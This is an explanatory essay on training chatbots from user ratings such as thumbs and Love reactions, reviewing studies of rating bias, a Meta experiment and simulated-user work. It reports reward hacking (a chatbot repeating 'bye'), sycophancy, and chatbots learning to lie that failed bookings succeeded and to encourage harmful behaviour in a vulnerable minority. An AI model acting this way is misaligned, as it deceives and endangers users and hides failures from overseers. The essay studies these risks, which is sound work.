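A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records how someone feels about one reply, usually before they have seen its consequences. A person whose bad business plan gets praise from a chatbot may press thumbs up and lose her savings a year later. TAMER relied on trainers who could judge the long-term effects of a move within seconds, but people often ask a chatbot for advice because they can't judge those effects themselves.

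Even an experienced user can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by developers at Google. Their paper, *Reading Between the Lines*, warns that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

They also measured how rarely people rate answers. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant. The developers used the thumbs on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot used a different button even less often. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add by holding a finger on the message.

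Low rates alone wouldn't matter much to a company with millions of users, if the people who responded were typical. But a small difference in who presses can reverse the result. Suppose 10,000 people get an honest answer and another 10,000 get a flattering one:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who find it useful | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of them who press thumbs up | 0.5% | 1.5% |
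| People who don't | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them who press thumbs down | 3% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs up and thumbs down | 40 and 60 | 90 and 20 |

The honest answer helps more people, but only 40% of its ratings are positive, compared with 82% for the flattering answer. Adding more users would not correct this, because the people who press the rating buttons would still differ from those who don't.

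The numbers in the table are invented, but real feedback also depends on the situation. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonds with the chatbot, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that people readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. For more serious problems, such as a potentially harmful answer, some participants skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for counting votes. A developer who relies on thumbs may hear least about some of the worst failures. Replacing the button may not help, since participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives in the study, which included five stars and a separate flag.

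People may also express themselves differently in what they type. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for approval or annoyance in the developers' next messages. They found annoyance in about 7% of turns and approval in about 1%, whereas the players in Sophie's Kitchen gave mostly positive rewards. They suggest that people often have to complain to get a better answer but don't need to praise a good one. These figures are rough because the model's labels matched those of human readers only 75% of the time. Still, a learner that assumed every group of users had the same bias towards praise would misinterpret these developers' messages.

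### What happens when a model learns to be liked

The best evidence on this question comes from a randomised experiment on Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a Love reaction, using a million replies from real conversations. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and this prediction, varying only the weight on the prediction, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

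| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because the three versions were otherwise identical, we can attribute these differences to the Love reward, whereas we can't isolate the effect of the thumbs feedback in the GPT-4o update. The larger increase is convincing but small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 reactions per 100,000 messages. The smaller one is less certain because Han and colleagues treated every message as independent, although the same person can send many, and even with that assumption the result was barely statistically significant.

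The chatbot said goodbye more often because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to say it even when the conversation wasn't ending. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a learner earns the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

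The chatbot also became more cheerful, and its safety score fell. The Love prediction sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot agreed with false claims or encouraged bad decisions, so their experiment supports only part of OpenAI's explanation. It shows that rewarding approval can change a chatbot's tone and make it less helpful, but not that it produces the kind of agreement seen in GPT-4o.

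*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback from simulated users could teach a chatbot more harmful behaviour. Another language model played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. On both tasks, the chatbot's responses were almost all acceptable at first, but it learned to give the harmful ones within a few rounds of training.

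Williams and colleagues then assumed that only some users would reward such encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users could easily hide this behaviour.

These results depend on how the researchers set up the simulation. They had a model write the users' backgrounds and told it to hint that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent, which probably made them easier to recognise than real vulnerable people. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general, but think it plausible for a minority. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce when harmful answers get more approval, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in public use.

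OpenAI plans to test for sycophancy, but a general test may miss a model that flatters only a few people. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse on existing sycophancy tests after training than before. Adding safety data to the training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

### Why developers still use the button

A thumbs rating takes little effort, and even a tiny response rate produces a lot of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI. If each had received only one reply a week and users had rated 0.1% of those replies, that would have been 500,000 ratings a week. Cobot, by comparison, received feedback on 3,171 actions in five months.

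The feedback also comes from people with real questions, an advantage that most of the experiments on teaching by reward lacked. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who judge answers by a company's guidelines, may not share the priorities of ordinary users.

Developers can also use the signal without training a model to maximise it. Han and colleagues checked their Love prediction against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which they had directly trained to earn Love reactions. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the reaction rate, so they could use it to spot, before release, a new version that users would like less. That correlation may not hold for a version trained to raise the score, because the training can exploit the prediction's mistakes.

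More recent work at Meta makes limited use of thumbs ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. They also tried models that predicted five user signals, including thumbs down and Love reactions, but kept only the two that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether she would give a thumbs up. They used these two to select replies for the model to imitate, but not as a reward in reinforcement learning, because user data remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

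Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased how widely people used the product, by up to 8.8%, and how intensively they used it, by up to 19.4%. Thumbs played a small role, so they can't account for much of the increase. More use also doesn't prove that people are better off, since a flattering character might keep them talking too.

Relying on annotators does not prevent over-optimisation either. Version 12, the exception among the eight, had a win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor when scored by a reward model trained on conversations with the public, but only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. Intensity of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two scores, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

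Users' written comments can give the reason behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they are hard to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on such comments improved results on MTBench, a common chatbot test, but not on a harder test. When a stronger model used a comment to improve a weaker model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than a fresh answer from the stronger model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is more optimistic, and compares revisions that use a person's comment with revisions based only on the conversation.

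Nam and colleagues recommend using signs of annoyance or approval more modestly, to help developers decide which conversations to read. A developer can then find out whether an answer was wrong or just unwelcome, but she will still miss bad answers that users were happy with.
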